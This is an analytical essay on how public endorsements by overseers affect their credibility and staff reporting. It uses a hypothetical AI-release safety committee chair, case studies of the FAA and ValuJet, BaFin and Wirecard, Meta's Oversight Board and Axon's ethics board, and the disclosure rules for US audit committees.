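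It may also help to ask the committee how it reached its decision instead of whether the decision turned out well. Tetlock and Mellers discuss this choice for intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Supporters of judging the process warn that analysts who answer only for results may defend a failed forecast as fundamentally right but wrong about the timing. A chair who answers only for results could likewise insist that the model was safe and that users had misused it. Critics reply that judging the process can become a ritual in which people work at looking rigorous. The advice to judge the process is sensible, but its experimental support is weak. A 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw that Tetlock and Mellers cite on this point failed to replicate in 2021, according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*.

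Most of these studies tested individuals, often students or volunteers who spent an hour or a weekend on a task. None followed a standing committee. A chair who speaks for the same company for years could become more biased than a debater who changes sides between rounds. But she also has written standards, colleagues who may object and a professional reputation, any of which could restrain her. The experiments still suggest that taking a side tends to bias judgement towards that side, even without payment or bad faith, and by enough to matter in close cases. They do not show that it makes a careful committee approve everything.

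### What employees decide to tell the committee

A committee also depends on what people inside the company tell it. Suppose that three weeks after the launch an engineer discovers that her team ran one of the cyber tests on an earlier version of the model. She has to decide whether this is serious and, if so, whether to tell the committee, leak it to a journalist or say nothing. She has never attended a committee meeting and knows the committee mostly from the launch film, so she has to guess from the film whether the committee would treat her as a useful source or a nuisance.

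This example uses invented numbers to show how much the guess can matter. Before the film, she thinks going to the committee has a 50% chance of getting the problem fixed and a 10% chance of her manager finding out who complained. After it, she puts these chances at 30% and 20%. A leak has a 60% chance of forcing a fix and a 30% chance of exposing her. She counts exposure as a loss of 200 units if she went to the committee and 400 if she leaked. She values a fix at 100 units, while a colleague who knows about the same problem and feels more strongly about it values a fix at 300.

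| Option | Expected value to the engineer | Expected value to her colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the committee, before the film | 30 | 130 |
| Tell the committee, after the film | −10 | 50 |
| Leak to a journalist | −60 | 60 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 |

The engineer and her colleague would both have taken the problem to the committee before the film. After it, the engineer says nothing and her colleague leaks, so the committee learns of the problem from a newspaper or not at all. Either way, the company loses the chance to fix it quietly.

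The film could also encourage staff to report problems, because a chair who appears beside the company's leaders may look influential enough to get them fixed. If the engineer still thought the committee had a 50% chance of fixing the problem, she would report it, because doing so would be worth 10 units to her even at the higher risk of exposure. Staff who have dealt with the chair in person may pay little attention to the film. The kind of confidentiality ombudsmen offer would reduce the risk of exposure, but it would not reassure someone who expects the committee to do nothing.

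Research on accountability gives some reason to expect the discouraging effect. An employee who reports a problem can already know her audience's view from its public endorsement. In work from 1985, summarised in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, Tetlock assumed that people generally want to keep the approval of those they answer to. *Do the Right Thing* tested professionals from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting, and found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. Tetlock and Mellers see a similar danger in intelligence agencies, where analysts who depend entirely on politicians' approval may be afraid to bring them unwelcome news.

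This is weak evidence about internal reporting. The advertising study measured what people emphasised in a meeting, where the worst outcome was some awkwardness, and Tetlock and Mellers described a risk they had not measured. None of this work tested whether employees report fewer problems to an overseer who has praised their employer. The effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. A company could estimate it roughly by asking staff anonymously, before and after a launch, whom they would tell about a safety problem.

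If staff do become more cautious, the committee may not notice. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) ran three experiments on people who had received bad news about an earlier decision, and found no bias in how they searched for further information. The chair may therefore look for problems as diligently as before but still miss those that staff don't report. Suppose one release in ten has a serious hidden problem, and staff normally report 60% of such problems and never raise false alarms. If the committee hears nothing, the chance of a hidden problem falls from 10% to about 4%. If staff now report only 20% of problems, hearing nothing lowers the chance only to about 8%. A committee unaware of the change will still think it is about 4% and see little reason to ask for more tests.

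## Four overseers that took a public position on the organisation they oversaw

Real cases matter more than experiments on bias, but they are harder to interpret because people tend to examine an overseer's public statement only after something has gone wrong. In 1996 American transport officials vouched for an airline the day after one of its planes crashed. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator acted against critics of a company that collapsed the next year. In 2025 Meta's Oversight Board welcomed a policy change before it had studied the details. Only Axon's ethics board opposed the company it oversaw. It voted against a company plan in 2022, and most of its members resigned when the company announced a larger one.

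### ValuJet, 1996

ValuJet was a low-fare American airline that began flying in October 1993 and grew very fast. Its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), belongs to the Department of Transportation. At the time, federal law required the FAA both to promote aviation and to regulate its safety.

The FAA had plenty of warning about ValuJet. Senator William Cohen listed the documents that showed this at a June 1996 hearing of the House Subcommittee on Aviation, whose transcript was published as *Aviation Safety* (1996). In September 1994 an inspector found that one ValuJet aircraft had made 148 flights while unfit to fly. In February 1996 the FAA told the airline's president in a memo that ValuJet had no structure in place to handle its growth. That month an internal report recommended that the FAA consider recertifying the airline immediately. According to Representative James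 Oberstar, this recommendation never reached David Hinson, the head of the FAA, or Anthony Broderick, its senior safety official. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA did begin a 120-day special review in February, after four safety incidents in two months.

ValuJet was already using the regulator's name to reassure the public. A month before the crash, its president said in a press release that the FAA knew the airline to have "an excellent record of self-audit". On 11 May, Flight 592 caught fire and crashed into the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Over the next five weeks, officials took these positions:

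- 12 May: Federico Peña, the Secretary of Transportation, said near the crash site, "ValuJet is safe to fly." Fumento (1996), in *Pena Leaves Town With Head High — And Bloody Hands*, a hostile opinion piece, also quotes him as saying that the airline had in some cases exceeded the FAA's standards.
- 14 May: Hinson told a Senate committee that when the FAA called an airline safe, it was safe. "There is no grey area," he said.
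- 15 May: Hinson ordered a 30-day intensive investigation of ValuJet.
- 11 June: Hinson repeated to Bud Shuster, who chaired the House transportation committee, that ValuJet was safe.
- 12 June: FAA staff in Atlanta had a tentative agreement with ValuJet that would have let it keep flying 36 planes.
- 17 June: After some 2,000 inspections, ValuJet accepted a consent order and stopped flying.

The order cited 34 incidents, at least 13 of them from before the crash. Broderick agreed under oath that the decision rested on a new analysis and not on new events. He said the Atlanta inspectors had at first seen isolated problems and then began to see a pattern. That is a reasonable basis for a regulator to change its mind. But Shuster had heard an unqualified assurance six days before the grounding, and he noticed that officials had visited the White House on the day they announced the grounding.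 He said a rational person could conclude that politics had played a part. Hinson and the department's general counsel testified that the FAA had made its decision before the meeting. They might have faced less suspicion if Hinson had said throughout May that the FAA had been reviewing the airline since February and did not yet know the result.

A licensing body has more trouble than the chair in the launch film in avoiding vouching for a company. Cohen quoted one of the officials' statements as, "The airline is safe; otherwise, we wouldn't allow it to fly." On that reasoning, every airline with a certificate has the FAA's endorsement, and an official who declines to call an airline safe seems to be calling it dangerous. Hinson could still have described the certificate, the review and the open questions, but he may have lacked a standard to cite. Mary Schiavo, the department's inspector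 general, testified that her office had found the FAA had no definition of safety, or of when an airline had compromised it.

The hearing also bears on whether staff tell an overseer what they know. Cohen's staff had interviewed more than 40 FAA inspectors, but only one would testify, with his or her identity concealed. The inspectors were evidently afraid of their own managers. The officials' praise of ValuJet in May cannot have caused that fear, because the inspector testified two weeks before the crash.

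Most of the evidence about the officials' standing is commentary. The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *Questions for the FAA* said that Peña and Hinson "now have a credibility problem". The head of the American Society of Travel Agents also questioned Hinson's credibility, according to Aviation Week's *ASTA, Woodside Travel Question FAA Actions In ValuJet Crash Aftermath*. Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996) reported that Broderick left the agency partly because Hinson was considering splitting up his office, though Broderick testified that nobody had suggested he retire. In August the FAA found that ValuJet was complying with the rules again. It assigned seven full-time inspectors to the airline, three more than before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ValuJet May Be Back in the Air Next Week*.

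Section 401 of the U.S. Congress' *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* (1996), which became law on 9 October, is titled "Elimination of dual mandate", but it changed the law less than that title suggests. It made safety and security the highest priorities and removed the word "promoting" but kept "encouraging". In their report on the bill, the congressional negotiators wrote that they did not intend it to change the FAA's organisation or functions. They wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict, so they were trying to repair independence in appearance. A July 2026 copy of the U.S. Code still lists "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics" among the aims of federal aviation policy. Schiavo had argued for dropping promotion from the mandate, but had also warned that deleting the words would achieve little unless the agency's culture changed.

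### BaFin and Wirecard, 2019 to 2020

BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, supervised trading in the shares of Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich. BaFin and a separate body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), shared responsibility for checking Wirecard's published accounts. When the Financial Times reported suspected accounting fraud at Wirecard in early 2019, the share price fell. BaFin suspected that people were manipulating the market. In February it imposed a two-month ban on new short positions in Wirecard, which are bets that the share price will fall. In April it filed a criminal complaint whose targets included Financial Times journalists.

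Neither step was a statement that Wirecard's accounts were sound. A regulator can reasonably pursue market manipulation even when the company is dishonest, because traders can use a true story in an illegal scheme. But outsiders could reasonably infer from these steps that BaFin trusted the accounts, and that trust was weak evidence of their accuracy unless BaFin had examined them.

In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing and collapsed. Byrne reported for the trade publication AML Intelligence that police arrested its former chief executive, Markus Braun, and Interpol sought its former chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek. The European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, to look into German supervision. ESMA published the result that November as *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines*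 (2020).

This review is better evidence than an editorial, because ESMA judged both German bodies against written guidelines. It found that they had selected Wirecard's financial reports for examination late or not at all. It also found two weaknesses in BaFin's independence. ESMA said in its press release that BaFin lacked information about its employees' shareholdings. According to the text reproduced in EU Reporter's *ESMA identifies deficiencies in German supervision of Wirecard financial reporting* (2020), ESMA also saw "a heightened risk of influence" because BaFin reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail, sometimes before it acted. Gulf Times' *EU watchdog slams Germany for lapses in Wirecard fraud* reported that some members of BaFin's market abuse team had bought and sold Wirecard shares, and that BaFin's internal controls had not detected the trades.

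ESMA's inquiry shows that BaFin supervised Wirecard's accounts badly and had weak safeguards for its independence, but it did not judge BaFin's action against the critics, which was the conduct that most resembled vouching. ICAEW's *ESMA identifies German supervisory failings in Wirecard case* (2020), from a British accountancy body, notes that the review did not directly address market abuse or short selling. Giegold (2020), a German member of the European Parliament, complained that the review had therefore left out the short-selling bans and the charges against journalists.

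The reforms focused on the same problems as the review. A deputy finance minister said the government would ban BaFin staff from trading shares in companies they regulated. According to Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke*, ESMA judged the overhaul a success in a later report but still asked for more independence from the government and stricter disclosure of staff trades. These remedies address financial interests and political influence, but an honest official with no shares could still have acted against Wirecard's critics before anyone had properly checked the accounts.

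### Meta's Oversight Board, 2025

The Oversight Board decides appeals about posts on Meta's Facebook and Instagram and advises the company on its policies. It operates independently, but Meta funds it, as GigaLaw's *Oversight Board Criticizes Meta for Limits on Fact-Checking* points out.

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace outside fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users and loosen its rules on divisive subjects like immigration and gender. The four co-chairs of its Oversight Board responded that day in *Oversight Board to Engage with Meta on its Fact-Checking Replacement* (Aswad, McConnell and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that the Board "welcomes the news" about fact-checking, although they still planned to work with Meta in the coming weeks to understand the changes in greater detail. They also thanked Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs,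 and looked forward to the leadership of his successor, Joel Kaplan.

Of the changes Meta announced that day, the co-chairs welcomed only the one to fact-checking, and an update posted above their statement promised a review of the others. Many readers would have missed the distinction because Meta announced all the changes together. By the next day, one co-chair was "very concerned" about the possible effects on minority groups, according to PinkNews' *Meta Oversight co-chair ‘concerned’ by moderation changes* (2025).

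The Board's formal response came in late April, when *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (Oversight Board, 2025) announced rulings on 11 cases and made 17 recommendations. The Board said Meta had announced the January changes hastily, had departed from its regular procedure, and had not said publicly what human rights checks, if any, it had carried out beforehand. It asked Meta to assess the effects of its new hate-speech rules, report to the Board every six months, and keep comparing users' notes with professional fact-checking, especially where false information could endanger the public. When the co-chairs welcomed the change in January, they had not asked how the notes would compare with fact-checking, which was the main question about the new system.

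The April criticism was a finding or close to one. The Board cited Meta's commitment to United Nations human rights principles as the standard, named the missing evidence, and included the same concern in a ruling on two posts about migration. It also published minority opinions where members disagreed. The January statement mentioned no vote or disagreement, so readers could not tell how many of the Board's 21 members shared the co-chairs' view.

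Meta quoted its Oversight Board selectively. According to InnovationAus, it welcomed the Board's decisions to leave up or restore posts but did not address its decisions to remove others. An overseer's finding doesn't prevent a company from doing this, but readers could compare Meta's statement with the rulings and see what it had left out.

It is hard to say how the Board's standing changed. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the Board has begun to tolerate more harmful speech, whereas the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the Board's view of free expression is too limited. The Board's own *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* describes the Board as a success. All three are commentary, and the first two depend heavily on how much speech the writer thinks a platform should allow. A critic might also distrust the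 Board because of its funding, regardless of what its co-chairs said in January.

### Axon's ethics board, 2022

Axon makes Tasers and other equipment for the police. Its AI ethics board could only advise, but it published its own reports, so the public could learn what the company was considering and what the board thought of it. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members say they believe this arrangement led Axon to keep facial recognition out of its products, withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, and support laws on licence-plate readers. Outsiders could check these decisions, but the board's influence on them is the members' own claim.

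In spring 2022 Axon asked its ethics board about a small trial of drones carrying Tasers, which police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial, set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead anyway, and began work on a public report. Then, after mass shootings in Buffalo and in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan on 2 June. It would station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, later said he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting it. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), he said the board's operating principles required Axon to consult it first.

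Four days after the announcement, nine of the 12 members resigned. At most eight of them can have voted against the smaller trial, so at least one member who had not opposed it also left. This suggests the scale of the new plan, or the company's failure to consult the board, mattered at least as much as the members' original objection.

Axon halted the project as they resigned, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The resignations may have been the reason, but a plan to put armed drones in schools would have met fierce opposition anyway. Smith had defended the plan a few days earlier as a possible way to save lives and a subject for public debate. *Taser-Drone Developer Axon Faces Newly Published Criticism* describes the full report on their objections that the former members later published, when they could no longer press those objections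 as board members. By September 2023 Axon had bought a maker of military drones, The Markup reported.

### Did the public position cause the damage?

Any of these overseers might have lost credibility even if it had said nothing publicly. If the FAA had stayed silent about ValuJet, it would still have had to explain the fire and why almost 5,000 inspections before the crash had not led it to ground the airline. Lopez, summarising the official accident report for FlightGlobal, wrote that the fire started in oxygen generators carried illegally as cargo. The investigators blamed ValuJet for failing to supervise the contractor that had prepared the generators. They also blamed the FAA for not acting on a 1988 recommendation about smoke detection and fire-fighting equipment in cargo holds. Public anger about these failures could easily be mistaken for anger about Peña's assurance.

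Schiavo, who worked in the same department, offers a partial comparison. She had questioned ValuJet's safety since February 1996 and said so on television after the crash. She did not have to reverse herself in June, and the grounding made her look right, but she was still criticised. Representative William Lipinski, who had asked for the hearing, objected both to officials who vouched for things they could not substantiate and to those who made "headline-grabbing pronouncements" without first using the proper channels. Unlike Schiavo, the officials who had vouched for the airline faced the question of why they had said something their own agency's files cast doubt on. The endorsement therefore probably did some damage of its own, though the hearing gives no way to measure how much.

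The German case allows a similar comparison, between BaFin and FREP. FREP examined company accounts and had no part in the ban on short selling, yet ESMA criticised it too, including for how it conducted its examinations. BaFin would probably have suffered much of its disgrace for its poor supervision of the accounts alone. ESMA also said that Wirecard's collapse had undermined investors' trust in capital markets. This is plausible, but it is an assertion, and it concerns trust in the markets, not in BaFin.

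Polls could separate these causes only if they were taken at the right times. For ValuJet, a pollster would have needed to ask about trust in the FAA before the crash, in early June, and after the grounding. The change between the first two polls would reflect both the crash and the assurances, and the change between the last two would reflect both the FAA's reversal and the news about ValuJet's maintenance. The pollster could then show some people a version of the story with Peña's assurance and others a version without it, and compare their answers.

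People also remember endorsements that failed and forget the rest, which creates a selection problem. Hinson told the House hearing that American airlines had a fatal accident only about once in every 1.82 million departures. If each FAA certificate counts as an endorsement, nearly all of these endorsements held up on any given flight. Suppose committees A and B from the earlier example each review 1,000 releases, 900 of them adequate. Committee A endorses 10 of the inadequate releases and committee B endorses 80. A historian who collected only failed endorsements would find some from both committees and might describe them in the same words. The historian would need the total number of endorsements and refusals to see that A's praise was usually well founded.

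The same bias hides regulators who declined to vouch for a company and so avoided embarrassment when it failed, because they give journalists little to write about. These four cases therefore can't show how often vouching ends badly. They are more useful for comparing what each overseer did before it spoke and how it changed course afterwards.

| Overseer | Work done before speaking | Public position | Change of course |
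|---|---|---|---|
| US transport officials | A special review was under way, and critical reports were on file | Endorsement: "safe to fly" | Stopped the airline after five weeks |
| BaFin | Little or late examination of the accounts | Action against critics, easily taken for an endorsement | Wirecard collapsed more than a year later |
| Meta's Oversight Board | None on the details of the change | A welcome, with a promise to review the other changes | Criticised Meta in rulings after three and a half months |
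| Axon's ethics board | Deliberation and an 8–4 vote | Advice against the trial, with conditions in case it went ahead | Nine members resigned |

### Timing, wording and the ability to reverse

Peña and the Oversight Board's co-chairs both spoke within about a day of the event, when journalists most wanted a comment and the overseers knew least. The Board could have waited with little harm, since no user's safety depended on its immediate opinion of fact-checking. Peña was under more pressure, because people held tickets for the next morning. He could have told them truthfully that the FAA had not found grounds to stop the airline and was still looking. Officials said something close to this in one statement Cohen quoted, that they had "not found a basis" for shutting ValuJet down. If they had said only that, the June grounding would have updated their position instead of contradicting it.

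The Axon board is the only one of the four that finished its review before taking a position, and nothing that happened later contradicted its advice. Even so, Axon could ignore the board's vote and break its promise to consult, and the members' strongest response was to resign. They could do that only once, and they then lost their view of Axon's plans, which they had considered one of the main benefits of serving. A careful finding protects an overseer's credibility, but an overseer that wants the company to wait for its advice also needs some authority to stop or delay a decision.

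The other three differed in how easily they could change their positions. The Oversight Board could do so without retracting its January welcome, because users' appeals kept bringing it cases in which it could comment on Meta's new rules. BaFin's position was harder to undo. A temporary ban on short selling expires, but once a regulator has made a criminal complaint, prosecutors decide what happens next. Withdrawing the complaint would also have signalled to the market that BaFin had begun to doubt Wirecard, which would have been awkward while the accounts remained unexamined.

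The FAA reversed itself fastest, even though its leaders had spoken in the most absolute terms and, given the research on escalation of commitment, might have been expected to defend ValuJet for longer. But the recommendation to stop the airline came from the Atlanta office, not from Peña or Hinson. The office's manager and three principal inspectors reviewed the results and passed their conclusion up the chain of command. Broderick knew of no one who dissented, and Hinson accepted the recommendation on the morning of 17 June.

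## Audit committees and auditors

The FAA staff who recommended grounding ValuJet had not promised the public that the airline was safe, which may have made it easier for them to change their minds. In financial reporting, American listed companies deliberately separate the job of overseeing the company from the job of speaking for it. Managers prepare the accounts and present them to the public, an outside auditor gives an opinion on them, and a committee of directors supervises both the managers and the auditor but says very little in public.

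### Who signs and who speaks

Suppose a software company sells a three-year service contract for $30 million, and its managers record the whole sum as this year's revenue. The outside auditor thinks only $10 million belongs in this year. The audit committee hears both sides, because American rules make it responsible for resolving such disagreements. If the managers refuse to change the figure, the auditor can withhold a clean opinion. If they correct it, the committee recommends that the board put the corrected accounts in the annual report. The chief executive then tells investors that it was a good year, and the committee does not have to give a view on that.

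| Step | Who signs | Who speaks in public |
|---|---|---|
| Management prepares the accounts | The chief executive and chief financial officer certify them | Management |
| The outside auditor examines them | The audit firm signs its opinion | The auditor, through the written opinion |
| The audit committee oversees both | Members' names appear under a short report | The committee, through that report |
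| Management presents the results | The company issues a press release | The chief executive and chief financial officer, usually on a call with investors |

The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Arthur Young* that an auditor issues a qualified opinion to accept the accounts except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion if they do not fairly present the company's position.

An audit committee does not repeat the audit. *Audit Committee Disclosure*, the 1999 SEC rule that created the committee's public report, explains that members who "reviewed" the accounts need not have followed an auditor's procedures. The rule also required auditors to review quarterly accounts before a company files them, but it let managers announce the results to the press earlier.

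The division between overseeing the company and speaking for it is not complete, because directors also sign the company's annual report. The SEC regarded the committee's recommendation as already implicit in those signatures. A committee member may therefore sign the company's own document, though as one director among several.

### An independence test based on money and control

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress ordered stricter rules for audit committees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The SEC responded by adopting Rule 10A-3 in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that breaks the rule, but they first give it a chance to correct the problem.

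The eCFR's current *Listing standards relating to audit committees* requires every committee member to be a director of the company. A member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company, apart from her pay for serving on the board and its committees. The ban extends to fees paid to her spouse or to a law firm in which she is a partner. She also may not be an affiliate, meaning someone who controls the company, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. She may own shares, and she does not count as controlling the company if she holds no more than 10% of the voting shares and is not an executive officer.

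If the chair in the launch case sat on the board of a listed company, she would pass this test, since she takes no fee and owns no shares. Appearing in the film would not change that, because the rule covers payments and control, not public statements.

Rule 10A-3 also requires the committee to appoint the auditor, set the auditor's pay and oversee the work, and the auditor must report directly to the committee. The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide the money the committee decides it needs for them. The committee must also set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. An engineer who doubted a safety test would want a similar way to raise her concerns without going through her manager.

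### A report that does not praise the accounts

In 1999 the Blue Ribbon Committee, a panel sponsored by the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers, recommended that each audit committee state in its public report that it "believes" the company's accounts are fairly presented, which would have made the report an endorsement. Because of concerns about legal liability, the SEC instead proposed that members say whether they had become aware of anything that led them to believe the accounts contained a material untruth or omission. Companies objected to that as well, warning that qualified people would refuse to serve.

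In the final version, which survives in the eCFR's *Corporate governance* as Item 407(d) of Regulation S-K, the committee must state whether it:

- reviewed and discussed the audited accounts with management;
- discussed with the auditor the matters that auditing rules require them to discuss;
- received the auditor's written disclosures about independence and discussed them with the auditor;
- recommended to the board, on the basis of that work, that the accounts go into the annual report.

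The audit committee members' names appear below the committee's disclosure. *Audit Committee Disclosure*, a practical guide from the law firm Cooley, advises companies to "say the magic words" and to print the names without signatures.

In these four statements, the committee describes its procedure and makes a recommendation, but does not call the accounts accurate or the managers honest. The auditor reports whether the accounts meet a published accounting standard. A committee could add praise, since Item 407 sets only a minimum.

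Fear of lawsuits explains much of this restraint, but some supporters also thought the wording was more accurate. The chief financial officer of Mallinckrodt, a drug company, told the SEC that it "better describes the audit committee's oversight role". The Blue Ribbon Committee had conceded that audit committee members could not practically do more than question the information they received and rely on it. Such a committee can honestly report its questions and its recommendation, but it has a weaker basis for vouching for the accounts.

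The fixed form also prevents selective praise, since investors would notice if the recommendation were missing one spring.

### The auditor as a public watchdog

*Arthur Young* began when American tax officials found $7,830 in questionable payments by Amerada Hess, an oil company. The officials demanded the papers in which the company's auditors had estimated how much extra tax it might owe. These papers identified the "soft spots" in the company's tax return. Amerada told the auditors not to comply. A divided appeals court protected the papers, reasoning that companies would be less open with their auditors if tax officials could read them.

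The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that part of the decision, reasoning that the risk of an unfavorable audit opinion would keep companies open with their auditors. The Court wrote that the auditor's "public watchdog" function requires "total independence from the client at all times".

The decision settled a dispute about tax papers and set no rule on what auditors may say in public. The Court also offered little evidence that the threat of an unfavorable audit opinion makes companies disclose information fully. It accepted that full disclosure to auditors was desirable and left Congress to weigh that against the government's need for information. Managers may likewise tell any overseer with duties to the public less than they would tell a confidential adviser, unless withholding information has consequences for them.

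The board that writes the international code of ethics for accountants addresses advocacy more directly. It defines an advocacy threat as the risk that an accountant will promote a client's or employer's position so far that it compromises the accountant's objectivity (IESBA, 2025). Its examples include promoting a client's shares, arguing for the client in a dispute with outsiders, and lobbying for legislation on the client's behalf, none of which requires saying anything false.

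An accountant who spots such a threat has to ask whether a reasonable and informed third party would find it acceptable. If not, she must remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it, or turn down the work. One safeguard is to give the other service to a separate team with its own reporting line. The code treats some threats as too serious for safeguards, so an audit firm may not promote an audit client's shares or act as an advocate in court for a listed audit client.

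The code allows accountants who work inside companies to promote their employer's legitimate aims if they say nothing false or misleading, because nobody expects an independent opinion from them. IESBA includes non-executive directors in this group, so the code's strict limits on advocacy by auditors don't apply to an accountant on an audit committee. Rule 10A-3 and Item 407 don't prohibit her from praising the company either. Audit committee members stay quiet mainly out of custom and legal caution, and because speaking for the company is already the chief executive's job.

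### Do the committees do real work?

A committee could satisfy all these rules and still approve whatever it receives. *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (Beasley and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with 42 audit committee members at American public companies about six areas of their work. Many members tried hard to monitor financial reporting and avoided joining committees that existed for show, but the interviews revealed both real monitoring and ceremony in all six areas. Answers differed notably between members with and without accounting expertise, and between those appointed before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

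People describing their own diligence have reason to exaggerate it, so the admissions that work was ceremonial are probably the more reliable half of this evidence. *Audit committee role* (2019) gave a bleaker picture. It drew on interviews with 33 people who attended audit committee meetings at listed companies in Tunisia, and concluded that the committees lacked the means to do what the law expected of them.

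Statistical studies link independence to better accounts, up to a point. *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (Klein, 2002) examined 692 annual observations of large American companies from the early 1990s. Companies whose audit committees had a majority of independent directors showed less sign that managers had used accounting estimates to adjust profits. Those with fully independent committees, which Rule 10A-3 now requires, showed no clear further improvement. Companies that choose independent directors may also be better run in other ways, which could explain part of the link.

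Audit committees' reports about their own work also seem to be somewhat informative. *Overseeing the external audit function* (Bratten, Causholli and Sulcaj, 2022) combined the oversight activities that committees at S&P 1500 companies reported into a single measure. Companies whose committees reported strong oversight had better audits, judged by audit fees, restatements and signs of profit adjustment, and the market reacted positively to such reports. However, higher fees do not necessarily indicate a better audit, since auditors may charge more for riskier clients.

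Other research, however, links fuller audit committee reports to problems with a company's accounts. Cunningham, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation without Intention*, review studies on both sides. Among these, Sahyoun and Magnan found that banks that adjusted their profits more also published more about their audit committees, and Draeger and colleagues found that companies expanded their committees' reports after having to correct their accounts. A fuller report can therefore come from a diligent committee or from a company repairing its reputation, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

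*The effects of internal audit role and reporting relationships on investor perceptions* describes an experiment in which 84 MBA students found a company's disclosures more credible if its chief internal auditor reported to the audit committee instead of the chief financial officer. The students had only a description of the reporting line to judge by, so the appearance of independence was enough to raise their trust. The experiment did not test how they would react to a committee member who praised the company.

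### When standard wording tells readers little

The four prescribed statements rarely help investors tell which committees do real work. In an invented example, committees recommend 99.9% of sound accounts and 98% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.02, so an investor who was 90% confident that the accounts were sound becomes 90.2% confident after a recommendation. The auditor's opinion and the managers' legal exposure have to provide almost all of the remaining reassurance.

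Cunningham and colleagues asked why committees do not say more. Between September 2021 and April 2022 they interviewed 30 audit committee members from 29 American companies, five people who prepare company disclosures, and 14 investment professionals. Thirteen of the companies published only the legal minimum. Fourteen said more, but mostly copied wording used by their peers or recommended by the accounting profession. Only two tried to show investors how their own committee worked. The researchers had deliberately sought out such companies, so the true share is probably smaller.

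Committee members took investors' silence as satisfaction, while investors said they had too little information to ask useful questions. One of the two exceptions had asked investors what they wanted. Its committee now describes each year which of the company's risks it focused on and what it did about them, such as meeting particular managers or training its members. This still describes procedure, but unlike the standard wording, it would differ between an active committee and an idle one.

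The SEC has considered requiring audit committees to disclose more. Its *Possible Revisions To Audit Committee Disclosures* (2015) acknowledged a concern that the existing rules, mostly from 1999, might not let investors judge a committee's performance. The SEC asked about disclosing how often the committee met the auditor, how it promoted the auditor's scepticism, and why it kept or replaced the audit firm. It received more than 100 comment letters but adopted no new rule, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Making Audit Committee Disclosure More Transparent Requires Investor Feedback* (2023). Companies told the SEC that extra requirements would only produce more boilerplate. Voluntary disclosure has grown slowly. Across 12 topics an industry body tracks, the average share of S&P 500 companies volunteering information rose from 20% in 2014 to 35% in 2021.

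Britain goes further and requires audit committees to publish a report on their work. Al-Shaer, Malik and Zaman (2021), in *What do audit committees do?*, treat even these reports as possible attempts to manage readers' impressions, so a legal duty to write more does not establish whether readers can trust the reports.

Another remedy is to require auditors to say more. Under rules that Britain adopted in 2013 and the United States phased in from 2019, auditors of large companies describe the matters they found hardest to judge and how they dealt with them. The software company's auditor might report that the timing of revenue from long contracts was hard to judge, and say which contracts it tested. Readers learn where the accounts are most open to doubt, even if the opinion is clean.

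Investors may not make much use of the longer auditor's report. In *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) found no significant change in how investors reacted to annual reports after the British reform. Investors may already have known about the difficult areas from the company's own disclosures or from analysts. In that case, the longer report could still be useful for a company that few analysts follow.

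### Enron and the problem of who pays

Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, had a well-qualified audit committee. Its chairman was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. The other members included a former head of the American futures regulator and a former British energy minister. A US Senate subcommittee concluded in 2002 that Enron's board had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting. The company's auditors, Arthur Andersen, had told the audit committee in 1999 that some of Enron's practices were high-risk, but no director asked for a second opinion.

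Some members also had ties to the company. The former minister had a paid consulting contract with Enron, and Enron had given money to a cancer hospital that another member ran. Rule 10A-3 would now keep the former minister off the committee. It would probably not exclude the hospital's president, because the rule defines indirect fees as payments to firms that sell the company services such as legal or financial advice, which doesn't cover donations to a hospital.

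Audit committees already had to report to shareholders by the time of Enron's last annual meeting, in May 2001, so Enron's shareholders received the required statements a few months before the collapse. The committee used the restrained language of an overseer, but this protected nobody because its members had not acted on what the auditors told them. Separating the reviewer from the spokesperson removes one source of false reassurance, but it does not make the review thorough. In 1978, SEC staff warned Congress that a committee whose members shared management's interests could be "worse than having no audit committee at all", since it would look effective without being so.

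Enron shows that an audit committee's credentials do little good if its members are unwilling to press awkward questions, though one notorious failure does not mean that qualified committees usually fail.

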